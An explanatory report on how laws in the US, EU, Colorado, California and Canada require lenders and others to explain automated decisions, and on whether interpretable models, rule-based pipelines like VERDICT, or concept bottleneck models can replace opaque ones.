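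The language model raises a different problem because Regulation B treats any method that is not a statistically sound scoring system as "judgmental", a category written for human loan officers. The reasons given for a judgmental decision must relate to the factors the person deciding actually reviewed. If the lender writes "length of employment" because the model gave that reason, but Nadia's job dates made no difference to the decision, the notice is inaccurate and an applicant can sue the lender over it.

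#### What the regulator withdrew

In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates US consumer lending, said in a circular that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons for an adverse decision. It also said that a lender's failure to understand its own model is no defence. The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025, along with many other guidance documents.

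The withdrawal removed the CFPB's clearest statement on the subject, but the Act and the regulation still require lenders to give specific reasons, and neither makes an exception for complicated models. Lenders may reasonably expect less enforcement from the CFPB, but a court could still reach the circular's conclusion from the Act and the regulation alone.

The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026. The summary in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) lists three subjects: unequal effects on protected groups, statements that discourage people from applying, and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. It does not list refusal notices.

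The change on unequal effects gives the lender less legal reason, for now, to find out what its opaque fraud detector responds to. The Act forbids discrimination by marital status, among other things. Under the old regulation, a neutral rule could be unlawful if it fell much harder on one group without good justification. The CFPB now holds that the Act does not allow claims based on such effects, though the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether it does. If the override refused divorced people unusually often because they still shared accounts, the CFPB would no longer consider that pattern alone a violation.

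### Colorado and California

From 1 January 2027, two state laws extend duties to explain beyond credit. Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024 but repealed it before it took effect. *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026) describes sustained opposition from industry and a lawsuit that the AI company x.AI filed and the federal government moved to join.

The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers lending, jobs, housing, education, insurance, health care and essential public services. It applies when a tool's output "materially influences" a decision, meaning the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. Nadia's 6% estimate did not affect the outcome of her first application, so the lender would owe her no explanation of the default model. This condition is much the same as the but-for test, and a lender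 needs good logs to check whether it is met.

Within 30 days of an adverse decision, the organisation must describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language. It must also explain how to get further details, such as the tool's name, version and developer, and where the data came from. The applicant can have wrong data corrected and can ask for a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". Nadia could use the right to correction to restore her missing $700 of income, but not to change her fraud score, because the Act does not require anyone to correct scores or predictions.

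The statute does not explicitly require that the applicant receive the principal reasons. The term "principal factors" appears only in the definition of meaningful human review, which requires the reviewer to have enough information to understand what produced the output. Nadia's first clerk would not have met that standard, because the clerk could not see the fraud score.

#### The gap for fraud detection

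Like the EU's AI Act, the Colorado Act makes an exception for fraud. It excludes "activities relating to technologies used for fraud prevention" from the decisions it covers. A separate clause removes the duty to explain where an explanation would compromise fraud-prevention programmes required by law. The text does not settle whether the lender's override falls under the first exclusion. The lender would say it does, but Nadia could reply that refusing a loan is a lending decision whatever triggered it.

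The exclusion would harm her less than it would other people, because federal law still entitles her to the reason for a credit refusal. A tenant whom a landlord rejects over a fraud score has no general federal right to a reason. In credit cases, the Colorado Act accepts the federal notice in place of its own if that notice also meets the state's requirements.

#### Draft rules and their critics

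The state's attorney general has to write detailed rules before the Act takes effect. An August 2026 draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), went well beyond the statute. It required organisations to give specific principal reasons. If one of those reasons was a score, the organisation had to disclose the score and the personal data behind it. One example was a tenant who scored 82 out of 100 for risk of damaging property. Organisations also had to disclose any factor that caused an automatic refusal.

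Under two clauses of Colorado's draft rules, an organisation breaks the law if it is "not able to explain" how the tool influenced the decision, or cannot accurately explain the principal reasons. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026), a law firm's advice to employers, concludes that employers will not be able to use a tool for decisions in Colorado if its supplier cannot produce the principal reasons behind an individual output.

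That wording may change. The department issued a revised draft on 6 October, and the US Chamber of Commerce objected to much of it. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argues on the Chamber's behalf that disclosing scores would help people reverse-engineer fraud and credit models. Under the revised draft, an output would also be presumed to be a material influence whenever the decision-maker had reviewed it and the outcome agreed with it, unless the organisation showed otherwise. Crenshaw objects that this presumption confuses correlation with causation, since a reviewer may reach the same conclusion independently.

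The objection is logically right. However, an applicant cannot show that a reviewer copied a score, while the organisation can test for this by giving its reviewers matched files with different scores. It therefore seems reasonable to place the burden on the organisation, provided it can meet that burden with such evidence. The revised draft allows it to rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that the reviewer independently examined substantial information.

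The Chamber also wants the rules to confirm that fixed if-then cut-offs set by people are not covered tools. That would exempt the lender's 8% rule and its 0.90 threshold, even though they are the easiest parts of the pipeline to explain.

#### Enforcement

The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* sets 1 January 2027 as the deadline for final rules, after a public hearing that began on 26 October. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, an organisation will usually get 60 days to fix a violation before enforcement begins, if it can be fixed. Crenshaw quotes a letter in which the department promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adjust.

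The lawsuit may delay even that. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) quotes a court order that stops the attorney general from acting on violations of the old law or its replacement. The order covers any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on x.AI's request to block the law. Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026) reported that enforcement was still suspended in early October.

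#### California's narrower trigger

California's new regulations give people a right to more detail, but in fewer cases. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares the two states. A person in California can learn how the tool processed their information, including its parameters and the specific output, and how the business used that output. But the right applies only if the tool replaces human judgement, so it does not apply if a reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision.

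No clerk reviewed Nadia's first refusal, and a language model alone made the second decision, so both decisions would meet this condition. She might still get nothing, because California's privacy law exempts much of the personal data that lenders handle under federal financial privacy rules. The regulations are likely to matter more to job applicants.

### Canada's impact assessment

Canada's federal government regulates its own automated decisions through a Directive on Automated Decision-Making. Before a department uses a system, it must complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. Two of the questions are whether the algorithm is a trade secret and whether its workings will be difficult to interpret or explain. Answering yes to either raises the system's score. The total score determines which of four impact levels the system falls into. Higher levels bring stricter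 duties, such as outside review and having a human make the final decision.

At the upper two levels, a department that denies someone a benefit or service must explain the decision without being asked. The explanation covers the system's role, the data, the criteria, the output and the principal factors behind the decision. None of the other laws requires this much in a single notice. The requirement applies to every component that shaped the result, including a fraud detector.

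The Directive does not apply to private lenders. If Nadia had applied for a federal benefit instead of a loan, officials would have had to consider the opacity of each component before using it. The other laws mostly address opacity only after an applicant has been harmed. The questionnaire is weak because the department fills it in itself, and one answer about opacity is only a small part of the total score. A department can admit that its algorithm is hard to explain, accept the extra safeguards and still use it.

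### Does any of these laws forbid an opaque component?

None of these laws bans any particular type of model. A lender may use a neural network, but it can break several of the laws if it cannot explain what the network did.

| Law | Position of an organisation that cannot explain the deciding component |
|---|---|
| GDPR | In breach if the decision was automated; trade secrecy only changes who sees the explanation first |
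| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | From December 2027, the supplier is in breach if users cannot interpret the output well enough |
| AI Act, Article 86 | In breach if the component counts as high-risk; fraud detectors for finance do not |
| US credit law | In breach after a refusal, with no exception for complex models |
| Colorado | In breach if it cannot describe the tool's role; under the August draft, also if it cannot give accurate principal reasons |
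| Canada's Directive | May use the component, but must accept stricter safeguards and still explain denials |

Article 13 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a ban on opaque systems, because it regulates their design before they make any decisions. But it requires only enough transparency for the user to interpret the output, and a supplier will say that a score with a summary of the main inputs is enough. US credit law is stricter in that the lender must give the true reasons for each refusal, but this duty does not apply when the lender approves a loan on the terms requested.

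How much these duties restrict opaque models depends on what counts as an accurate reason. If a regulator accepts Shapley values calculated against a sensible reference, a lender can produce principal reasons for almost any boosted ensemble, despite doubts about their faithfulness. Many of lenders' current refusal notices would fail if a regulator demanded proof that changing each cited factor would have changed the outcome. None of the laws specifies a test of faithfulness. The US commentary accepts more than one method of choosing reasons, and the EU Court suggested counterfactuals without requiring them.

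The laws are also easier to enforce against a lender that gives no reason than against one that gives a false reason. An applicant who receives an empty notice knows that something is missing, but Nadia's letter gave a specific reason in plain language, and she had no way to tell that it was wrong. A regulator could find out only by comparing such letters with the lender's records, and the laws differ in which records lenders must keep. Regulation B requires a lender to keep the application, any recorded information used to evaluate it, and the statement of reasons for 25 months. The EU's AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the systems' logs for at least six months. Colorado's Act sets a longer period of three years but covers only records "reasonably necessary" to show compliance, which might not include the fraud score from the day of the refusal.

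## What is lost by using only models that people can understand?

None of these laws stops the lender from using an opaque default model, but it could choose to replace its boosted ensemble with an interpretable model, which a person can follow from input to output without a second tool. This would not have protected Nadia from the fraud override, but it would make the estimate clear to everyone refused under the 8% rule. The lender might lose some accuracy, and researchers disagree about how much and when the loss is worth accepting.

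### Rudin's case against explaining opaque models

Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the best-known argument for interpretable models, mainly concerns tabular data, meaning records with named columns such as income and late payments.

Rudin argues that a separate explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the model in every case, the lender could use the explanation instead of the model. An explanation that matches the model for 90% of applicants is wrong for the other 10%, and applicants can't tell which group they are in. Even an explanation that closely matches the model may rely on different inputs. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple formula to the scores of COMPAS, the secret tool that the judge cited when sentencing Eric Loomis, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin points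 out that COMPAS may not use race at all, because age and criminal history are correlated with race and could produce the same pattern.

This argument is strongest against explanations that imitate a model, such as LIME's. A counterfactual explanation is true for an applicant if the lender has confirmed it by rerunning the model. Rudin objects that several counterfactuals may be true at once, and that the lender doesn't know whether an applicant would find it easier to save money or to get a better-paid job.

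People are also more likely to make mistakes when they use complicated models. COMPAS requires more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant. If staff mistype 1% of them, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). The score also does not account for how serious the current crime is. Rudin thinks many judges may not know this, though they would see it at once if the model were open.

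Rudin reports that opaque models are often no more accurate than interpretable ones on tabular data with meaningful columns, and calls the idea of a necessary trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. In a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more by interpreting its results to find and correct faults in the data. Rudin argues that opaque models persist partly because a company can charge for each prediction of a secret model, but would struggle to sell a rule that anyone can copy.

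Rudin considers two possible legal rules. One would ban opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs as well. The other, weaker rule would require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

### How interpretable models work

#### Scorecards

People have written scorecards by hand since at least 1928, when one gave prisoners points for being a "ne'er do well". RiskSLIM, an algorithm that Rudin describes, instead uses past cases to set the points. It searches for the combination of whole numbers from −10 to 10, one for each possible line of the scorecard, that predicts best, with a penalty for each line it keeps.

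One of its scorecards predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested within three years. Four of its five lines add a point each, for example for two or more prior arrests or for being 18 to 24 at release. The fifth subtracts a point for being 40 or older. The total, s, converts to a probability:

p = 1/(1 + e^(1 − s))

A total of 1 therefore means a risk of 50%, and a total of 3 means 88%.

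#### Optimal sparse trees

An ordinary tree-learning program never reconsiders a question it has chosen, so it may use 200 conditions where 5 would give the same accuracy. A program for optimal sparse trees looks for the best tree as a whole. It minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of endpoints

where λ is the accuracy the lender would give up to make the tree one endpoint smaller. With λ at 0.01, a tree with 5 endpoints and 11% errors scores 0.16. A tree with 9 endpoints and 9% errors scores 0.18, so the program prefers the smaller one.

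There are too many possible trees to try each one, so these programs use theorems that rule out large groups of trees at once. CORELS, which Rudin helped develop, applies the same idea to lists of if-then rules. It took CORELS under a minute to find the best list for a Florida dataset on reoffending.

#### Additive models

An additive model gives each input its own curve:

log[p/(1 − p)] = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₘ(xₘ)

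Here p is the chance of default and β₀ is a constant. To work out Nadia's estimate, the clerk would read the height of the income curve at $3,100, the late-payment curve at one, and so on, then add up the heights. Scorecards also belong to this family (*Interpretable Machine Learning*, 2021).

The explainable boosting machine, or EBM, is a popular additive model built from small trees, like a boosted ensemble. Each tree used for the curves can take only one input, so all the trees for income add up to a single curve that the lender can print. Suppose the missing $700 raises an estimate from 5% to 6%, as it did for Nadia. In an additive model, the same mistake adds 0.19 to the left-hand side for everyone with the same two income figures, whatever their debts. If one of them had an estimate of 20%, it would rise to 23%. With an ordinary boosted ensemble, the lender would have to run the model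 again to find the effect on another applicant.

A model with one curve per input can't capture inputs that matter only in combination, so many programs add a few terms for pairs of inputs, each of which the lender can plot as a grid. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports that these terms substantially improve accuracy and keep the model interpretable, but that additive models are highly interpretable only if they are simple enough. A clerk could inspect any part of a model with 87 curves and 40 grids, but couldn't keep the whole model in mind.

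### Why a simple model is often among the best

Rudin also offers a technical reason to expect accurate simple models. It concerns the set of near-best models, which researchers call the Rashomon set:

{f : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε}

L(f) is the error of a model f, f* is the model with the lowest error, and ε is the extra error the lender will accept.

The set of models with nearly the best accuracy is often large, because past cases don't settle which model is best. Suppose a lender tests its models on 10,000 past applicants, and the best model gets 10% of them wrong. Chance alone can easily shift that figure by 0.3 percentage points, so the test gives little reason to prefer this model to one that gets 10.2% wrong. Rudin notes that very different kinds of model often do about equally well on the same data, which suggests that the set contains many models. If these models also differ widely in their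 predictions, some of them probably make nearly the same predictions as a simple model. That simple model would then be nearly as accurate and would also belong to the set.

Rudin hedges this argument with words such as "probably", and it can fail in several ways. If the outcome follows a complicated pattern with little noise, few models come close to the best one, and they may all be complicated. The type of simple model also matters. Suppose cards and shops each come from one of two countries, all four combinations are equally common, and a payment is fraudulent exactly when the two countries differ. An additive model without pair terms can do no better than guess, while a tree that splits on both countries classifies every payment correctly. Raw inputs such as pixels are another problem, because a short rule about individual pixels is useless.

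The set also depends on which model is used for comparison. Rudin suggests measuring accuracy against boosted trees. If a new kind of model predicts much better than they do, L(f*) falls and the simple models may drop out of the set. Even when a simple model is in the set, finding it can be slow. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* reports significantly longer training times for models designed to have a sparse structure.

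When many models are equally accurate, whether an applicant gets a loan can depend on which one the lender happened to choose. Two models that each get 10% of cases wrong can disagree about as many as 20% of applicants. Rudin sees this variety as an advantage because experts can pick the model that makes the most sense to them, but an applicant who is refused might still ask why the lender chose that model.

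### The case for tested accuracy

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued against requiring interpretable models in medicine. Engineers understand the forces on a bridge well enough to explain why it will stand, but doctors often have no comparable knowledge of their treatments. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they were still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood after half a century of using it.

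Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning, but clinical trials showed they were wrong. London concludes that where doctors lack causal knowledge, they owe patients evidence that a method works better than the alternatives. A less accurate model can miss illnesses and lead to needless tests, so London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless other benefits make up for the harm.

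London adds that doctors' own judgement is opaque, since it draws on associations in their heads that nobody else can inspect. Others object to a double standard, because society accepts the reasons people give after a decision but wants to see a machine's inner workings. This is a good objection to replacing an accurate model with a less accurate person, but a weaker one to using an interpretable model, because the lender is then choosing between two machines. A single model may also decide 100,000 cases, so a fault in it can do more harm than one clerk's bad habit.

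Using only models that people can understand can reduce accuracy, but it can also let people find and correct errors. Rich Caruana and colleagues studied models that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. A neural network was the most accurate, but it predicted that patients with asthma were less likely to die than average. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care lowered their risk. Caruana and colleagues chose less accurate models that they could read and correct.

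London replies that the network correctly predicted who was likely to die given the care hospitals already provided, and that the mistake would have been to use it to decide who needed care. London would therefore allow each model only for the exact task on which researchers have tested it, compare it with current practice in trials on new patients, and keep checking it afterwards. These requirements are sensible, but somebody has to notice that predicting deaths under existing care is a different task from deciding who needs care. A test on past patients would not reveal the difference, because the network predicted their deaths well, but anyone who read that asthma lowered the risk would be suspicious at once.

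London also points out that readable models carry a risk, because people may mistake an association for a cause. A curve showing that borrowers with older accounts default less often does not prove that waiting would make anyone a better borrower.

*The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends interpretable models against the charge that preferring them is a "lethal prejudice". Defenders of these models can point out that a correct diagnosis helps a patient only if a doctor believes it and acts on it properly, so a model's test accuracy is only part of what matters.

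### What the accuracy comparisons show

Older comparisons mostly support Rudin's view. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites a finding by the statistician David Hand, from more than 15 years earlier, that simple models often reached over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of datasets.

Rudin compares COMPAS, which predicts reoffending, with three rules that CORELS learned from data on Broward County, Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. They have similar rates of false positives and false negatives to COMPAS. This comparison is weak evidence about modern opaque models, because experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, but Rudin also cites studies in which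 interpretable and standard machine-learning methods predicted reoffending about equally well. Anyone reading the rules can see that they treat men and women differently, whereas the court in Loomis's case was unsure how COMPAS used gender.

In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest and told entrants to build an opaque model and then explain it. According to Rudin, interpretable models did just as well as opaque ones on the contest's data, and an additive model won one of the prizes.

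*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) is a broader test of 16 kinds of model on 51 datasets. The table shows the tuned models' results on three of the datasets. Each figure is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case, such as a defaulter, above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Prediction | Plain weighted sum | Additive model (EBM) | Boosted trees (XGBoost) | Best tuned model |
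|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment of home-equity credit (FICO's data) | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.797 | 0.801 |
| Default on credit cards | 0.745 | 0.783 | 0.785 | 0.788 |
| Whether a driver accepts a coupon | 0.735 | 0.807 | 0.842 | 0.851 |

On both credit datasets, the additive model comes within 0.002 of the boosted trees, which is less than the usual variation between test runs. The plain weighted sum does much worse on the credit card data, so a lender that tries only the simplest interpretable model may overestimate how much performance it would lose by choosing a model people can understand. The additive model is clearly worse than the boosted trees at predicting coupon use. It is also worse on a protein dataset, with a typical error of 4.23 compared with 3.39 for the boosted trees.

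Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, likewise find no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability when comparing additive models with common opaque ones on tabular data. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compares interpretable methods only with each other, across 216 datasets. The EBM had the best overall results. For yes-or-no predictions, though, the results of most other methods overlapped heavily, and a dataset's characteristics did not predict which method would do best, so a lender would have to try several.

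#### Pretrained models for tables

The strongest recent evidence against Rudin comes from neural networks that developers train in advance, often on large numbers of invented tables. Such a network can make predictions for a new table without further training. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, reproduce the TabArena standings as of October 2026, which by then covered 99 entries. The standings use Elo ratings, as chess does. A model that leads another by d points should beat it on this share of datasets:

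1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

The last column below shows how much lower the error of the best model for each dataset was, on average.

| Model | Elo rating | Best model's error is lower by |
|---|---|---|
| Plain weighted sum, tuned | 949 | 35% |
| Additive model (EBM), tuned | 1,220 | 21% |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost), tuned | 1,336 | 18% |
| Kumo-Tabular, pretrained | 1,957 | 4% |

Boosted trees should beat the additive model on about 66% of datasets, but the small gap between 21% and 18% suggests that they often win narrowly. The leading pretrained model should beat the additive model on about 99%. The datasets are mostly ordinary tables with named columns, so Rudin's claim that complex models rarely do much better on such data now looks out of date as a general rule.

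Lenders may still lose little accuracy by using only models that people can understand. The standings average results from many fields, and the errors are benchmark scores, so a 21% difference does not mean 21% fewer wrong decisions. On the two credit datasets, the best tuned models of 2025 beat the additive model by only 0.002 and 0.005. Newer models may have widened the gap, which a lender can check by testing them on its own records.

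A pretrained model can also be partly readable. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) replaces the last step of such a model so that every prediction is a weighted average of the outcomes of past cases. On 55 datasets, the modified model performed about as well as existing pretrained models. With this model, the lender could show which past borrowers counted most towards Nadia's 6%. But a neural network would still set the weights, so the list would not show why those borrowers counted as similar to her.

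### Language and images

For text and images, an interpretable model can rarely do the same job as one that people can't understand. Rudin describes a partial exception, a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of its training images. It might match a bird's throat to the throat of a clay-colored sparrow, then add up the similarities. These networks are about as accurate as the networks they were adapted from. A person can see what the network compared, but can't follow how it measured the similarity.

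In medicine, the realistic alternative to a language model is often a doctor. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reports a test of MAI-DxO, Microsoft's AI system for diagnosis. On case records published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it made the right diagnosis up to 85% of the time, more than four times as often as a group of experienced physicians, and did so more cost-effectively.

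However, the physicians were at a disadvantage. The 21 generalists, who got 19.9% right, could not use search engines or textbooks or consult colleagues, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*.

The study used published cases, so it can't show whether new patients would recover more often. The 65-point gap may also be smaller in practice, because real patients forget symptoms and refuse tests. But if only a sixth of it remained, about 11 more patients in every 100 would get the right diagnosis, and a rule that allowed only interpretable models would prevent that. London's argument is strongest here, and Rudin's main argument hardly applies, because no equally accurate interpretable system is available. A doctor can also check many diagnoses with a further test, whereas nobody can check a default estimate when the lender makes it.

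### Putting a price on the difference

A lender can calculate what lost accuracy would cost it. Over 100,000 applications, a drop of one percentage point means 1,000 more wrong decisions. The lender gains $4 per $100 lent when a loan is repaid and loses $46 when the borrower defaults. On loans of $10,000, 1,000 wrongful refusals would therefore cost it $400,000, and 1,000 wrongful approvals would cost $4.6 million. The people wrongly refused would also go without loans, a harm that is not recorded in the lender's accounts.

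The lender should set this against the errors that people would find only because they could read the model. Let q be the chance that the model has a serious fault, and m the number of decisions the fault would spoil. Let r be the chance that staff would find it in an interpretable model, and t the chance that they would find it by testing an opaque one. On average, the interpretable model then saves this many decisions:

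q × m × (r − t)

Suppose there is a 50% chance of a fault that would spoil 5,000 decisions, and staff would find it 60% of the time in the interpretable model and 30% of the time in the opaque one. The interpretable model then saves 750 decisions on average, fewer than the 1,000 it loses. If the fault would spoil 10,000 decisions, the interpretable model saves 1,500 on average and is the better choice.

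The lender can estimate r and t by planting known faults in both models and asking its staff to look for them. It should not assume that r is high, because in the experiments with New York apartment prices, seeing how a simple model worked made people worse at correcting its large errors. But those people were judging one price at a time, while an engineer who reads a curve sees how the model treats everyone. The value of t is not zero either. Rudin mentions researchers who noticed that their neural network was using the word "portable" on X-ray images, which indicated the type of machine rather than the patient's condition.

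For the default model, the published credit results suggest that the loss of accuracy is so small that even a modest advantage in finding faults would outweigh it. The lender should start with an additive model and switch only if an opaque one does clearly better on the lender's own recent applicants. The extraction model is different, because no scorecard can read a payslip, and the clerk can check the model's figure of $3,100 against the documents.

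## How can a pipeline be changed so that its decisions can be explained?

The main change is to use opaque models only to extract facts from the evidence, and to make the decision by applying explicit rules to those facts. The lender needs an opaque model to read its applicants' documents, but it can limit the model's output to facts, such as an income, which a clerk can check and a fixed rule can use. If the model outputs "refuse" instead, the clerk has nothing to check except the model's own explanation.

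An explicit rule makes a decision explainable only if it uses facts that somebody can look up, such as whether money has moved between Nadia and the shared account this year. The fraud override was an explicit rule, but it explained little because it relied on Nadia's score of 0.93, and nobody could say what that score meant.

### VERDICT: a language model reads and a solver decides

*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) tests this design on clinical trials, where hospitals have to decide whether a patient meets a trial's written criteria. Its system, VERDICT, works in five steps:

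1. A language model splits the trial's criteria into separate conditions joined by "and", "or" and "not". Each condition keeps a link to the sentence it came from.
2. A language model looks for each condition in the patient's record. If the record settles the condition, VERDICT marks it "observed". If the record is silent but the hospital has a policy on missing information, the policy supplies a value and VERDICT marks it "imputed". Otherwise the condition stays "unresolved".
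3. A logic solver, a program that works out whether a set of conditions can all be true together, derives the decision.
4. A second solver lists the values that the decision assumes for unresolved conditions, and finds the smallest set of changes that would reverse the result.
5. A language model puts all this into words. It passes the decision on unchanged.

Write φ for the trial's requirements and S for the observed and imputed values. The patient is eligible if

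φ ∧ S is satisfiable

which means that some choice of values for the unresolved conditions makes everything true at once.

One test patient was a 65-year-old man with sudden chest pain and breathlessness after a hip replacement. The trial was for people with a blood clot in the lung. Its criteria, reduced to three conditions, were that the patient was an adult, was not pregnant, and had a clot confirmed by a scan. The record gave the man's age and sex but no scan result. VERDICT classified him as eligible and listed the scan among 12 things to confirm at his visit. If the policy had been to treat an unmentioned scan as not done, S would have contradicted φ, and the answer would have been "ineligible", with the scan as the one thing to change.

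Nobody can determine by logic alone which policy is right, and the choice affects some people more than others. The developers warn that a strict policy disadvantages patients with sparse records, who often have less continuous care or poorer insurance. A lender would face the same problem with applicants who are paid in cash. Copying VERDICT's leniency would mean approving people whose income nobody had verified, so the lender would need a third outcome, "incomplete", that triggers a request for the missing document.

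#### Accuracy and consistency

The developers compared VERDICT with direct matchers, which are language-model systems that decide from the text without a solver. They scored each system by F1, which has a maximum of 1. F1 is high only if the system finds most of the eligible patients and most of the patients it calls eligible really are.

On 552 pairs of patients and trials, with GPT-4.1 as the language model, VERDICT scored 0.900 and the best direct matcher 0.884. On a second benchmark of 363 pairs, with GPT-5-mini, the scores were 0.828 and 0.776. The first gap is small enough to be chance, and the labels on that benchmark came from a panel of GPT-5 judges that, like VERDICT, tended to leave missing information for a later visit. The cautious conclusion is that moving the decision into rules did not reduce accuracy. Adding a solver does not guarantee a good result, since an earlier system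 that also used one scored only 0.700 on the second benchmark.

Direct matchers were much worse at applying a policy consistently. When the developers put the policy on missing information into the prompt, the matchers reached the decision it required only 65% to 68% of the time, about as often as without the policy. When the developers applied the policy to each condition first and left the model only to combine the results, agreement rose to just 71% to 81%. Direct matchers can also reject patients on criteria that are not in the trial, whereas a solver can reject them only on its encoded conditions. One matcher rejected a 10-year-old with symptoms of sleep apnoea because the trial did not list children as eligible.

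#### Removing the stated objection

The developers also tested whether removing a system's stated objections reversed its decision. They had GPT-5 rewrite each rejected patient's record so that the objections no longer applied. They discarded rewrites that failed a second check and ran the system again on the rest. A clinician later judged a sample of the rewrites, and the developers used those judgements to correct the results.

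| System, using GPT-4.1 | Decisions reversed | After the clinician's correction |
|---|---|---|
| VERDICT | 84.3% | 80.9% |
| Direct matcher with the highest reversal rate | 65.0% | 72.7% |
| Most accurate direct matcher, asked what would have to change | 57.7% | 55.8% |
| Most accurate direct matcher | 48.9% | 51.4% |
| Direct matcher with the lowest reversal rate | 26.6% | 24.1% |

A patient who fixed everything mentioned in the last system's explanation would usually still be rejected. Asking a matcher directly what would have to change helped only a little.

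Once the text is in logical form, making the changes VERDICT states provably reverses the decision. It fell short of 100% here because a language model had to reread the record after the rewrite. Its lead is also less certain than it appears in the table. The clinician accepted only 7 of the 15 VERDICT rewrites in the sample, so the corrected figure could be anywhere from 56% to 95%, which overlaps with the range for the best direct matcher.

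#### Where VERDICT goes wrong

With GPT-5-mini, VERDICT disagreed with the official label in 59 of the 363 cases on the second benchmark, and the developers traced each disagreement to its cause. In 31 cases, VERDICT had interpreted the criteria correctly but filled a gap in the patient record differently from the people who made the labels. Another 14 came from labels that measured whether a trial was relevant to the patient, a looser standard than eligibility. Only 10 came from misreading the criteria. Of the other four, three involved conditions that could not be checked from any patient record, and one involved a trial whose text was missing a section.

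Misreadings are uncommon but easy to overlook. In at least 4 of 40 trials that the developers audited, VERDICT had encoded only part of a numerical range, such as by turning "aged 18 to 65" into "at least 18". The solver then applies the wrong rule to every patient, and the guarantee doesn't prevent this because it covers only what happens after the encoding. The developers also worry that reviewers who see a formal derivation will check the evidence that went into it less carefully.

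The patient records were synthetic and short, and lacked the contradictions common in real ones. One clinician compared 32 pairs of explanations and preferred VERDICT's in 24 and the other system's in 3. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may produce better explanations of their own decisions. VERDICT also made about seven language model calls for each pair, compared with one or two for a direct matcher, although the solver takes only milliseconds.

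A bigger obstacle for lenders is that VERDICT needs written criteria. Clinical trials and most public benefits have them, but no document states how late payments and debts combine into a 6% chance of default. That part of the decision has to come from past cases.

### Models that pass through named features

A concept bottleneck model learns from past cases but has to go through features that people have named. It has two stages:

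ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

The first stage, g, turns the input x, such as a photograph of a skin lesion, into predicted features ĉ, such as "irregular border". The second stage, f, predicts the outcome, ŷ, from those features alone. A doctor who thinks the border is regular can correct that feature and see whether the diagnosis changes. A lender could use the same design to turn a year of bank transactions into features such as "steady wage" and "rent paid on time".

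The weak point is that the features can carry information their names do not mention, which researchers call leakage. The first stage usually gives each feature a value between 0 and 1. Suppose it gives "rent paid on time" a value of 0.84 for punctual tenants in one postcode and 0.81 for equally punctual tenants in another. Both values mean "yes" to the clerk, but the second stage can learn to treat the two groups differently. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer? (2025)* shows a model that improved its prediction of "male" by hiding the name of a basketball team in the feature "young". Formally, a feature leaks if

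I(ĉ; y) > I(c; y)

where I measures how much one quantity tells us about another, c is the feature's true value, and y is the true outcome.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) traces leakage mainly to a mismatch between the features and the task. Its example is a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy. The right treatment depends partly on whether the cancer has spread, which the biopsy features don't record. Training the model for accuracy may lead it to encode signs of spread in a feature such as tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade then changes the recommendation for reasons unrelated to grade.

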